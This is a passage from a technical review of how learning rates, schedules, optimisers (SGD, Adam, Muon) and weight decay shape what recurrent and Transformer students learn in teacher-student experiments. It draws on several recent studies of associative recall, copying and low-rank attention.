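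Weak damping may cause similar trouble between the layers of a deep network. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many patterns of activity pass through each layer at nearly constant strength. Networks that had more of these patterns before training were much more likely to diverge during training.

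### A narrow band of rates on recall and copying

*Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports training over 3,000 networks to test how much the learning rate had affected earlier comparisons of recurrent networks with Transformers. The main task was a harder form of associative recall. Each sequence contains 4 to 64 pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and the network has to supply the partners of several tokens instead of one. Any token can come first in a pair in one sequence and second in a pair in another, so the network cannot memorise fixed roles.

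The study ran a separate sweep of learning rates for each combination of architecture, width and sequence length, with three random seeds. Attention did well over a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena (which uses long convolutions and gates in place of attention) scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow band. The grid of rates in an earlier study by Arora and colleagues (2023) could miss this band entirely.

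That study concluded that recurrent models solve the task only when their width roughly equals the length of the sequence. With a finer grid, two-layer Mamba networks solved it on sequences much longer than their width, so the earlier failures were not evidence of a limit on what Mamba could compute.

When the task was to copy a string of tokens, a Transformer similarly succeeded over a wide range of learning rates and Mamba over a narrow one. Mamba's accuracy also depended on the shape of the network. A 12-layer Mamba of width 1,024 had 0% accuracy. Doubling its depth raised accuracy to 16%, while widening it to 1,408 instead raised accuracy to 100%, with about 150 million parameters in both cases. A researcher who added layers to match Mamba's size to a Transformer's could have wrongly concluded that Mamba was unable to copy.

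Okpekpe and Orvieto go further and argue that Transformers and state space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that failure at a few learning rates is poor evidence of a limit on what an architecture can express. Hyena still lagged behind attention at small widths after tuning, and no learning rate can make a fixed-size state hold an unlimited amount of text.

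### Recall with a single layer

The sweeps also showed that Mamba needs only one layer for recall, unlike attention. On sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, a one-layer Mamba succeeded at width 64 and a one-layer Hyena at width 1,024, but one-layer attention failed even at width 2,048.

Transformers usually solve such tasks with induction heads, a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The second attends to the position after an earlier copy of the current token and outputs the token there. Given "K 7 B 4 K", the first head records at the 7 that the previous token was K, so at the final K the second head attends to the 7 and predicts 7.

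A one-layer network has room for only half of this circuit, but a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, can replace the first head. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution to the keys of one-layer attention, accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. Adding it only to the queries made no difference.

Mamba has its own convolution, but it still reached 98% when trained again without it. An earlier study found that a trained Mamba used its convolutions to match pairs. The two findings are compatible because a network may rely on a convolution when it has one, even though it can learn another method without it.

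Okpekpe and Orvieto report no clear evidence of induction heads in the one-layer recurrent models, but they base this on training curves and did not examine the models' circuits. Hyena's loss fell smoothly, whereas the formation of induction heads in Transformers usually causes a sudden change in loss. Mamba's loss showed a bump like the one in attention, so the evidence against induction heads is weaker for Mamba. Intervening on the state would be a better test, especially since the gated networks of Zucchet and colleagues also solved recall in an unexpected way.

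DeltaNet was about as tolerant of different learning rates as a Transformer, while Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, was only slightly more tolerant than Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that decay causes the difference. If a state keeps 90% of its contents at each step, a pair from 100 steps earlier contributes less than 0.003% of its original strength, so storing it barely lowers the loss. DeltaNet's updates don't have to shrink the state this way.

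This explanation and the curse of memory could both apply to the same run, although they seem to conflict because the curse arises when memories are too long. Early in training, the state fades quickly and the gradients from distant pairs are tiny, so the network needs fairly large steps to make progress. Once it has learned to remember, steps of the same size may be too large. Nobody has tested whether this combination produces the narrow band.

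### A study that found less sensitivity

Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, obtained a different result. They studied hybrids, which combine Transformer and Mamba layers, and checked their sensitivity to the learning rate because of Okpekpe and Orvieto's findings. On associative recall, networks made only of Mamba layers showed "remarkable resilience", but some hybrids with mostly Mamba layers had a very narrow band of good rates. The ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same for rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

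The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Depth.** Cooper and colleagues used eight layers, while Okpekpe and Orvieto used one or two for recall. A deeper network has more places to store a pair, so it may not need any one layer to learn a precise memory.
- **The task.** The keys in Cooper and colleagues' main recall task were two tokens long, which changes what the network has to store and compare.
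- **The length of the sweep.** Cooper and colleagues chose rates for recall after two passes through the training data, compared with 50 passes in Okpekpe and Orvieto's runs. A short run shows which rates make quick early progress, but the best rate for a long run may be different.
- **The highest score available.** Pure Mamba networks did worse than the best hybrids. A network that performs moderately at every rate looks insensitive, because it has no high peak to fall from.

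None of this shows which result is more typical. A good start would be an experiment that changed only the depth and kept the task and training length the same. Until then, a researcher can't assume that a recurrent student is or isn't sensitive to the learning rate.

### How the rate falls during training

The learning rate changes during most training runs. It often rises gradually from a low value, which is called warmup, and then falls according to a schedule. High rates move the weights quickly towards a good solution, and low rates let them settle.

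Zucchet and colleagues lowered the rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ along a cosine curve:

η_t = 10⁻⁶ + ½ (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁶)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. With batches of 64 sequences, their run had about 781,000 steps. The rate falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end.

They used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay. Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a weight moves by about the learning rate at each step if successive gradients are consistent, and by less if they aren't. The learning rates of the remaining steps therefore set an approximate limit on how far ν can still move at each stage of the run.

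| Share of the run completed | Learning rate | Farthest that ν can still move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 391 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 71 |
| 75% | 0.00015 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 0.000025 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.0000012 | 0.008 |

### How precise a memory has to be

These limits matter because a memory unit needs a λ extremely close to 1. The state goes through 31 updates between the first and last steps of a 32-step sequence. Over those updates, a stored value keeps 96.9% of its size with λ = 0.999 and 99.997% with λ = 0.999999.

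The difference is large compared with the final loss of Zucchet and colleagues' student, which was about 5 × 10⁻⁸. For a unit that should add up random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error averaged over the 32 steps is about 0.0027 with λ = 0.999 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ with λ = 0.999999. The exact figures depend on the other weights, but a student with memory units at 0.999 would have had a far higher loss.

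λ = 0.999 corresponds to ν = −6.9, and λ = 0.999999 to ν = −13.8. Moving from one to the other takes about 6,900 full Adam steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁶ it takes 6.9 million, almost nine times the length of the run. By the same limits, a unit still at λ = 0.999 after 78% of the run can no longer reach 0.999999.

Query units are easier to train, because moving λ from 0.001 to 0.000001 changes ν by only 0.69, which takes about 690 full steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³. If the rate falls too early, a student may therefore have precise query units but leaky memory units.

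If a memory unit starts at λ = 0.9 and the same cosine curve lasts only 10,000 steps, λ ends at about 0.9993, even if every step pushes ν in the right direction. The student then appears to have learned a slowly fading memory instead of a running total. A researcher might attribute the fading to the architecture, although the schedule caused it.

Adjusting λ directly would bring it to the right value in fewer updates but make it harder to stop there. One update of 0.001 could take λ from 0.999 to 1, and the next could take it to 1.001, where the unit would magnify an input about 22,000-fold over 10,000 time steps. Adjusting ν instead keeps λ from exceeding 1, and at λ = 0.999 a step of 0.001 in ν changes λ by only about a millionth.

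If the learning rate stays high until the end, the weights may keep moving by about 0.001 per step even near the exact solution, because Adam enlarges small gradients. A gate that should compute (2x)(3x) might then compute (2.001x)(3.001x), with a coefficient of 6.005 instead of 6. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the coefficient would be 6.000005.

Errors of this size can hide the structure a researcher is looking for. Weights that should be zero are only close to it, so an unused unit looks like one with a small influence. Gate rows that should merge into a single row leave a remainder. Stray coefficients also remain, and their effects grow with the size of the input. The student might have found the teacher's mechanism, but checks on its weights would not show this clearly.

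Halfway through the cosine run, the learning rate is still 0.0005, whereas a run planned to end at that point would have reached 10⁻⁶. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore a poor estimate of the final loss of a shorter run.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each architecture needs its own learning-rate sweep, because a shared rate can favour one architecture over another. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, trained Mamba and Transformer language models of three widths for 2,000 steps. With standard starting weights and one learning rate for the whole network, the best rates were as follows.

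| Width | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The best rate also depends on width, so an experiment that varies the size of the student should repeat the sweep at several sizes. Otherwise a student might seem to need extra units when it only needs a different rate. Maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules that sets the starting weights and learning rates according to the width, can reduce the work. Seo and colleagues used it and found the same best rate at every width from 256 to 2,048. They tested language models, so a researcher would have to check that the rules also work for a small recurrent student.

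The grid should extend beyond the best rate on both sides. Seo and colleagues' grid for Mamba started at 0.003, which was the best value at two of the three widths, so the optimum at those widths could be lower. In another of their sweeps, with plain gradient descent, the best rate at both widths was 100, the highest on the grid. They concluded that they could not tell from this sweep whether the two widths shared an optimum. When they extended a related sweep, the best rates were above 100, and a rate of 3,000 worked for the wider network but made the narrower one diverge.

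The spacing of a learning-rate grid matters as much as its range. Cooper and colleagues tried nine rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for one task, each about 1.33 times the one before, and four rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ for another, each about 4.6 times the one before. Suppose an architecture works only within a band of rates whose upper end is twice its lower end. The first grid would include a rate in any such band inside its range, but the second would miss the band more than half the time if it were equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale.

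Several seeds are necessary because a network near the edge of its band may succeed with one set of starting weights and fail with another. Long runs are also necessary, because short runs can rule out diverging rates with little compute but cannot show which rate will bring λ within a millionth of 1.

The choice of loss can also change which learning rate looks best. In one experiment, Seo and colleagues trained on a small dataset for about seven passes. A rate of 1.0 gave the lowest training loss, but 0.1 gave the lowest loss on new text. This matters less when a teacher supplies new sequences throughout training, as in the attention experiment.

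Researchers should report the results at every learning rate, not just the best one. Two students may reach the same loss at their best rates even though one succeeds at eight of nine rates and the other at only one. They have the same capacity for the task, but the second is much harder to train.

Zucchet and colleagues trained all their students, including the LSTMs and GRUs, with an initial learning rate of 10⁻³ and the same cosine schedule. To test whether this rate caused the LSTM's failure to match the teacher, researchers could try nine rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² with three seeds each, for a total of 27 full-length runs. If any run matched the teacher, tuning would explain the original failure. If all of them failed and the best rate lay well inside the grid, the learning rate would be a much less likely cause, though the shape of the schedule, the initial weights or the optimiser could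 still be responsible.

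## The choice of optimiser

The learning rate sets the length of each training step, and the optimiser determines its direction. Let W be one of the student's weight matrices and G the gradient of the loss, whose entries measure how quickly the loss rises with each weight. Three common optimisers turn G into different steps:

- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient itself: W ← W − ηG.
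- Adam keeps a running average m of each gradient entry and a running average v of its square: W ← W − η m/(√v + ε). The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. On the first step, every weight moves by about η, whatever the size of its gradient.
- Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the gradient into separate patterns, G = USVᵀ, where S lists their strengths. It then discards the strengths: W ← W − ηUVᵀ. In practice it approximates this split and applies it to a running sum of recent gradients.

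Suppose G has the rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). It is the sum of a pattern of strength 10 that changes all four weights equally and a pattern of strength 2 that raises the diagonal weights and lowers the other two.

| Optimiser | First step, divided by −η | Strengths of the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (6, 4), (4, 6) | 10 and 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

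If only one setting of the weights fits the data and every optimiser reaches it, the choice of optimiser affects only the speed of training. If many settings fit, the choice can also determine which one the student learns.

Suppose a linear student has weights w_1 and w_2, both starting at zero, and its only training input is (2, 1), with target 15. Its output on that input is 2w_1 + w_2. The gradient for w_1 is always twice that for w_2, so SGD ends at (6, 3). Adam moves both weights equally and ends at (5, 5). Both students have zero loss, but on the input (0, 1) the SGD student outputs 3 and the Adam student outputs 5. If the teacher's weights are (6, 3), SGD has found the teacher's function but Adam has not. Adding the input (0, 1) to the training data would leave just one solution. Muon also ends at (6, 3) in this example, because with a single row of weights it rescales the gradient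 without changing its direction.

### Why Adam suits separate memory units

The optimiser can also affect which architecture appears to learn better. *Recurrent neural networks* reports a teacher-student test with random linear recurrent networks as teachers, each with ten state entries. The students were a dense linear network and an LRU, each with 64 units and trained with Adam on sequences of 300 steps. When the teacher's memory was long, the LRU did much better than the dense network, with about a tenth of the parameters. Most of its advantage came from restricting connections to small groups of units.

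Zucchet and Orvieto found that the loss had almost the same range of curvatures in small dense and diagonal recurrent networks. In the diagonal network, however, the directions of highest curvature each involved only a few weights.

Adam scales each weight's steps separately, so how well it handles uneven curvature depends on whether the directions of high and low curvature line up with individual weights. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If each direction corresponds to one weight, Adam can take short steps in the first direction and long steps in the second. If the directions lie at 45 degrees to the weights, both weights have a curvature of 50.5, so Adam scales them alike and cannot adjust its steps separately for each direction.

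SGD uses one learning rate for all weights, so it doesn't benefit from this alignment. Zucchet and Orvieto infer from the curvature that training either network with SGD would be almost impossible. The diagonal student's advantage therefore comes from combining it with Adam. In the attention experiment, the dense student did about as well as the diagonal one, possibly because the sequences in that experiment were only about a tenth as long.

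### Similar errors, different predictions

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) measured how much the optimiser changes what a network learns. Their networks used data from the previous 100 days to predict how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They paired each of four architectures (a fully connected network, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer) with each of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon). After tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each of the 12 combinations, they trained each one 13 times and tested it on 564,795 held-out observations.

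The mean test errors were close, ranging from 0.575 to 0.591 on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. Only seven of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly. The other pairs didn't necessarily perform equally, because a non-significant difference can still be real. Equivalence tests confirmed that the errors were within 0.005 of each other for only 31 pairs.

To compare the predictions themselves, Cortesi and colleagues defined the distance between two networks f and g as

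D(f, g) = √(average of (f(x) − g(x))²)

where the average runs over the test observations. Let W_A be the average distance between two runs with optimiser A, and C_AB the average distance between a run with A and a run with B. Their ratio is

R = C_AB / ((W_A + W_B)/2)

If R is 1, changing the optimiser changes the predictions no more than repeating the training does, and if R is 2, it changes them twice as much as repeating the training does.

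They also trained each combination from three sets of starting weights, using the same three sets and the same data order for every optimiser. For these matched runs, they divided the distance between optimisers by the larger of the two within-optimiser distances, a stricter comparison. The ratio was between 1.3 and 7.8 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The two measures can disagree substantially, as they did for the two sequence architectures.

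| Architecture | Optimisers | R over 13 runs (95% interval) | Ratio in matched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Adam and Muon | 1.39 (1.24–1.56) | 1.31 |
| LSTM | Adam and SGD | 1.16 (0.92–1.46) | 5.30 |
| LSTM | Muon and SGD | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.69 |
| Transformer | Adam and Muon | 1.13 (1.04–1.22) | 1.01 |
| Transformer | Adam and SGD | 1.33 (1.18–1.49) | 1.72 |
| Transformer | Muon and SGD | 1.15 (1.06–1.26) | 1.56 |

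Switching the Transformer's optimiser between Adam and Muon had little effect. In the matched runs, the switch changed the predictions about as much as training from different starting weights did.

For the LSTM, the ratio comparing Adam and SGD was compatible with no effect in the first experiment but among the largest in the study in the matched runs. The ratio rose because the larger within-optimiser distance fell from 0.107 to 0.016. The distance between the optimisers was nearly the same in both experiments, at 0.090 and 0.087, so a large change in this kind of ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the distance between the optimisers has changed. In the first experiment, the LSTM made only seven passes through the data with SGD, and its runs varied widely. The matched runs used a longer budget and different settings, and were much more consistent.

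The optimisers also affected which past days the networks relied on. LSTMs trained with Adam depended mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave more weight to days in the middle of the 100-day window.

These differences may not all come from the optimisers' formulas, because each optimiser kept its own learning rate, weight decay and, in some cases, training length. Another experiment by Cortesi and colleagues suggests how much such settings matter. They continued training a fully connected SGD-trained network in two ways, once at the same learning rate and once at a tenth of it. After 20 more passes, the two versions' predictions were 0.055 apart, close to the 0.059 distance produced by switching the same architecture from SGD to Adam in the matched runs. Lowering the rate also reduced the training error further, so the original network had not finished learning.

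### Why noise may exaggerate the effect

Share prices are very noisy, so networks can make more widely differing forecasts and still have similar test errors. The expected squared error of a forecast is the unavoidable noise plus the average squared distance from the best possible forecast. The forecasts of the matched LSTMs trained with Adam and SGD were 0.087 apart. If the best forecast lay halfway between them, this distance would add only about 0.002 to each network's squared error of about 0.39.

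Two students that closely match a noise-free teacher must also closely match each other on inputs like the training data. If each has a typical error of e, their outputs typically differ by at most 2e. At the loss that Zucchet and colleagues reached, this bound is less than 0.0005. The optimiser could have a larger effect only on inputs unlike the training data or on how the students compute their outputs internally.

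The limit does not help with students that match the teacher poorly, such as the LSTM. Their errors are large enough that different optimisers could produce very different functions, and one optimiser might find a close match where another fails.

### Which functions training can reach

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) discuss such failures in general terms in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that an architecture determines which functions a network could compute, but the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training procedure determine which of those functions it can reach. Learnability therefore depends on both the architecture and the training procedure.

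Pascanu and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which are known to be Turing complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a computer can. The weights for some computations may lie beyond regions where the gradient almost vanishes and gradient-based training has no signal to follow. The recurrent networks that training can reach might then not be Turing complete. Pascanu and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not prove it.

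One experiment compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. Like AdamW, Shampoo rescales the gradient, but it also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. A small network learned to classify handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in one order, then in a second and a third. All three optimisers started from the same weights, and the researchers tuned each one separately.

Averaged over ten seeds, the network trained with Shampoo retained the earlier tasks best. Its hidden activity also had a lower effective rank, so it occupied fewer dimensions. In a related experiment on learning pairs of digits one after another, lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove Shampoo's advantage. These networks were feedforward and learned several tasks in turn, so the result may not carry over to a recurrent student with a single teacher. But it suggests that the number of units a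 student uses could depend on the optimiser.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimiser that multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.001 moves a thousand times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights then tend to stay near zero, and the network becomes sparse. So a researcher who finds many near-zero weights in a trained student cannot assume they come from the architecture or the task.

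One objection they discuss is that rewriting a network's parameters can have the same effect as changing its optimiser. The formula λ = exp(−exp(ν)) in the gated linear student is an example. A small SGD step on ν changes λ by about

−η (dλ/dν)² × (dL/dλ),  where dλ/dν = λ ln λ

At λ = 0.999 the squared factor is about one millionth, so SGD moves λ about a million times less than it would if it adjusted λ directly. Adam rescales the gradient, which largely cancels one of the two factors in the square. How well the formula works therefore depends on the optimiser, even though the formula looks like part of the architecture.

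### The order in which networks learn features

The choice of optimiser can also affect what a model learns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Spectral GD, a simplified Muon without momentum. Its theory begins with a two-layer linear network that learns several patterns of different strengths from small starting weights.

For a pattern of strength s, let a be the size of the corresponding weight in each layer, so the network has learned the pattern when a² = s. Gradient descent gives

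da/dt = a(s − a²)

Under gradient descent, the size a of a pattern of strength s at first grows like e^(st), so strong patterns grow much faster. Starting from 0.01 and growing at this initial rate, a pattern of strength 4 would reach its full size in about 1.3 units of time, and a pattern of strength 1 in about 4.6. Under Spectral GD, a grows at a constant rate that doesn't depend on strength, until a² = s. The pattern of strength 1 then takes 1 unit of time and the pattern of strength 4 takes 2. Gradient descent therefore learns the strongest pattern first and then adds weaker ones, while Spectral GD learns them together and finishes the weakest first.

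Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear self-attention trained on in-context linear regression. Gradient descent learns one attention head at a time, while Spectral GD learns all heads at once. The proof assumes that the starting weights line up with the main directions in the data, but simulations without this assumption gave similar results.

Learning everything at once is faster, but it can stop a network from finding structure that different parts of a task share. In one experiment, linear networks had to learn the same simple mapping from each of seven input sources to each of seven outputs, but were trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and Spectral GD both fitted the training data, but only the SGD-trained network also worked on the missing pairings. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, as the mapping requires.

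A second experiment used two-layer Transformers, which learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The Transformer trained with SGD handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

The effect of an optimiser evidently depends on the data as well, and Muon was not always worse than SGD. When the researchers added a pixel that gave away the label to images of digits, models trained with SGD relied on the pixel less than models trained with Muon if it was faint, but more if it was bright. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, although it compares Muon with Adam instead of SGD.

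### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

The ranking of architectures can reverse when they are trained with different optimisers. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) trained three kinds of network to predict physical dynamics, either with AdamW alone or with Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the other parameters. The table gives the best validation loss (lower is better).

| Network | AdamW | Muon and AdamW |
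|---|---|---|
| GRU | 5.864 | 4.990 |
| State space model | 6.922 | 5.403 |
| Transformer | 6.384 | 5.278 |

The GRU did best with both AdamW and Muon. But the state space model trained with Muon beat the GRU trained with AdamW, and its gap to the GRU shrank by more than half when both used Muon. The comparison used one fixed set of learning rates for each optimiser, so some of the improvement could come from the rates.

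Zucchet and colleagues trained all the students of their attention teacher with AdamW. Their success with the gated linear student would hold even if other optimisers failed, but their negative result shows only that LSTMs of the sizes they tried did not learn attention when trained with AdamW and one learning-rate schedule.

To separate the effects of architecture and optimiser, researchers could train every student with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuning the learning rate for each combination. Within each architecture, runs with different optimisers should use the same initial weights and training sequences, and the experiment should include several seeds. Muon works only on matrices, so another optimiser would have to train the λ values.

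The researchers should then repeat the checks on the students' internals, as well as comparing their losses. For instance, if the theory of Muon carries over, a gated linear student trained with Muon might match the teacher but spread the computation over more than 14 units. They should also report the distances behind any ratio like R, because students with almost no error could differ by 0.0004 across optimisers and 0.0001 within them, which gives a ratio of 4 for a negligible difference.

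No published recurrent teacher-student test appears to include this full control. Zucchet and Orvieto tuned the learning rates in their main comparison but used only Adam, and they based their conclusion about SGD on curvature. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues came closer. They derived a prediction for gradient flow and tested it with Adam, but they also changed the teacher and the student's connections, so the test does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

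Part of their theory extends to Adam. If B and C start out exactly equal, they have equal gradients and Adam changes them equally, so the student stays balanced and the guarantee for longer sequences still holds. Their proof that small random weights become nearly balanced does not apply to Adam, because it depends on how gradient flow makes the weights grow.

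## Weight decay

Weight decay can produce the unused units and low-rank matrices that researchers often take as signs of the structure a student has learned. Zucchet and colleagues used weight decay in their main experiment, so the 14 units they counted may partly reflect the decay.

### Two methods with one name

An L2 penalty adds ½μ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where μ sets the penalty's strength. For a weight w, this adds μw to the gradient, and the optimiser uses the sum as it would any other gradient.

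AdamW leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights in a separate step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write its two updates as

w′ = w − η m/(√v + ε),  w_new = w′ − ημw

The first is Adam's usual step, which here uses only the gradient from the data.

An L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay are identical with plain SGD but differ greatly with Adam. Suppose a weight w = 0.5 gets no gradient from the data, the decay coefficient μ is 10⁻⁴ and the learning rate is 10⁻³. Under an L2 penalty, the weight's only gradient is μw, which is small, but Adam enlarges it, so the weight gets close to zero within a few thousand steps. Under AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, the weight shrinks by one ten-millionth of its size per step.

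### Why an L2 penalty favours few active units

Suppose a gated unit affects the output through the product of two gate weights and a readout weight, abr = c. The penalty on these weights is proportional to ½(a² + b² + r²). For a given product, this cost is lowest when all three weights have the same size, |c|^(1/3), which gives

cost = (3/2)|c|^(2/3)

One unit with c = 1 has a penalty of 1.5, while two units with c = 0.5 each have the same combined effect and a total penalty of about 1.89. The penalty is therefore lower when one unit produces the whole effect. This difference depends on the number of weights multiplied together.

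| Weights in the product | One unit with c = 1 | Two units with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.89 |

When each unit contributes through a single weight, the penalty favours equal contributions from all units. In the full student, the path from input to output also passes through the output gate, and the additional factors make the penalty favour using few units more strongly.

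The L2 penalty also favours some weight settings over others that compute the same function. A gate with weights 2000 and 0.003 has a penalty of 2 million, while a gate with both weights at √6 computes the same product with a penalty of 6. A gate row that multiplies a memory unit by a query unit has a penalty of 1.5, including its readout weight. Computing that product as a difference of two squares takes two rows and has a penalty of at least 1.89. The penalty therefore favours the separation of memory from query that researchers look for in the student's weights.

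These calculations apply to AdamW only approximately, if at all. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that AdamW can settle at the same points as an L2 penalty whose strength is roughly ε times the decay. This requires training to converge fully, with gradients much smaller than ε. With the common value ε = 10⁻⁸ and a decay of 10⁻⁴, the equivalent penalty's strength is only about 10⁻¹².

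Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, reach a different conclusion for training on the full dataset at every step. If AdamW converges, it reaches a candidate solution of the original loss with no weight allowed to exceed 1/μ, where μ is the weight decay. For a decay of 10⁻⁴ this limit is 10,000, so it would rarely matter. A tighter limit would favour sharing, because one unit with c = 1 needs a weight of at least 1, while two units with c = 0.5 need none above 0.79.

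### What decay could have done in the main experiment

Zucchet and colleagues trained their student with AdamW and applied a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ to every parameter except the recurrent ones, which determine λ. After training, many weights were zero, which made the pruning possible. Weight decay seems an obvious explanation for the zeros, but they report no run without it.

The size of the decay makes this doubtful. Over the whole run, the learning rates add up to about 391. If the decay step includes the learning rate, as in the formula above, an idle weight keeps exp(−391 × 10⁻⁴), or 96%, of its original size, so decay alone could not have brought such weights to zero. But some versions of AdamW leave the initial learning rate out of the decay step, and in those the same setting would shrink an idle weight to about 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size. The paper does not specify the version.

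The training loss could have produced some of the zeros without weight decay. If an unneeded unit has λ = 0.5, its activity adds errors to the output, and training can reduce the loss by shrinking the unit's incoming or outgoing weights to zero.

Two memory units can share a job without causing any error, so something other than the loss must explain the absence of duplicates. It could be weight decay, Adam or the starting weights.

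The three redundant gate rows also suggest that weight decay had a limited effect. A single row would have a smaller L2 penalty than any set of rows that computes the same product, so the student had not reached the arrangement with the smallest penalty.

A researcher can reduce the influence of decay by counting independent quantities instead of units, because the number of quantities the student needs depends only on the function, while the number of active units also depends on training. In this experiment, the units with λ = 1 that receive only products of two input entries hold at most ten independent totals, however many such units there are. A student trained without decay might spread these totals over 30 units, but a linear change of coordinates would still reduce the 30 values to ten.

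### Why the recurrent parameters need an exemption

The paper gives no reason for exempting the recurrent parameters, but the formula λ = exp(−exp(ν)) suggests one. Decay would pull ν towards zero, where λ is exp(−1), or about 0.37. A unit with this λ keeps less than 0.005% of an input after ten steps.

With AdamW the damage could have been small. If the decay step is multiplied by the learning rate and no gradient opposes it, decay moves ν from −13.8 to about −13.3 over the run. The unit then loses 1.7 millionths of its contents per step instead of one millionth.

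An L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴ on ν would do far more harm. For a unit that sums random inputs over 32 steps, the penalty and the loss would balance at about ν = −7.9, or λ = 0.9996. The unit's squared error there would be about 0.0004, thousands of times the student's final loss.

Decay would also harm the query units, which need a positive ν to keep λ near 0. Pulling ν towards zero would give them a memory they should not have. Decay on ν pulls λ away from both 0 and 1, so it cannot directly explain why the student's λ values ended up near 0 and 1. The λ values are therefore better evidence of what the task required than the zeros in the other weights are.

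In a student that adjusts λ directly, weight decay would instead pull every λ towards 0. A researcher might mistake this for a natural bias towards short memories.

### Decay and the rank of attention matrices

Kobayashi and colleagues studied the effect of an L2 penalty on two matrices A and B that a network uses only as the product ABᵀ, such as the key and query matrices of an attention layer. They proved that this penalty has the same local minima as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which are the strengths of its separate patterns. Penalizing that sum tends to remove weak patterns completely, which lowers the product's rank.

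Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn patterns of strength 1, 0.6 and 0.2 from uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. With a penalty of strength 0.4, the network learns the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.2 and drops the third. A single matrix with the same penalty would learn all three, at about 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14. The low rank comes from penalizing two matrices that are multiplied together. The penalty also makes the outputs less accurate, so a strongly penalized student cannot match its teacher exactly.

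Weights can be low rank while every hidden unit remains active. In a plain linear layer, rotating the hidden coordinates leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the penalty does not favour aligning patterns with individual units. Gates multiply each unit separately, which removes this rotational freedom, so the penalty can favour zeros in particular units.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used AdamW to train a two-layer Transformer on associative recall with 20 pairs, varying the decay only in the attention layers. The rank of the matrix products fell as the decay increased. The same happened in a vision Transformer and in language models with 125 million parameters. In the language models, with the decay elsewhere held at 0.1, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 markedly reduced the rank but changed the perplexity only from 11.72 to 11.67. Two networks can therefore perform almost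 equally well and differ substantially in a property that researchers might attribute to the task.

The strength of the effect depends on the setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues trained larger language models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and also found that more weight decay lowered the rank. But the usual decay of 0.1 left their attention matrices almost at full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key-query product and had little effect on the value product.

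They also trained linear probes to recover a text's sentiment or topic from the models' hidden activations. The probes were generally more accurate in models trained with more weight decay. A researcher comparing how easily a regression recovers keys or values from two students should therefore check that both were trained with the same weight decay.

### Decay and competing strategies

Decay can also influence which of two strategies a sequence model uses. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained Transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a ninth to classify. During training, each kind of image always had the same label, and one of the first eight images always matched the ninth. A model could therefore classify the ninth image either by copying the matching image's label or by recalling the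 label from its weights.

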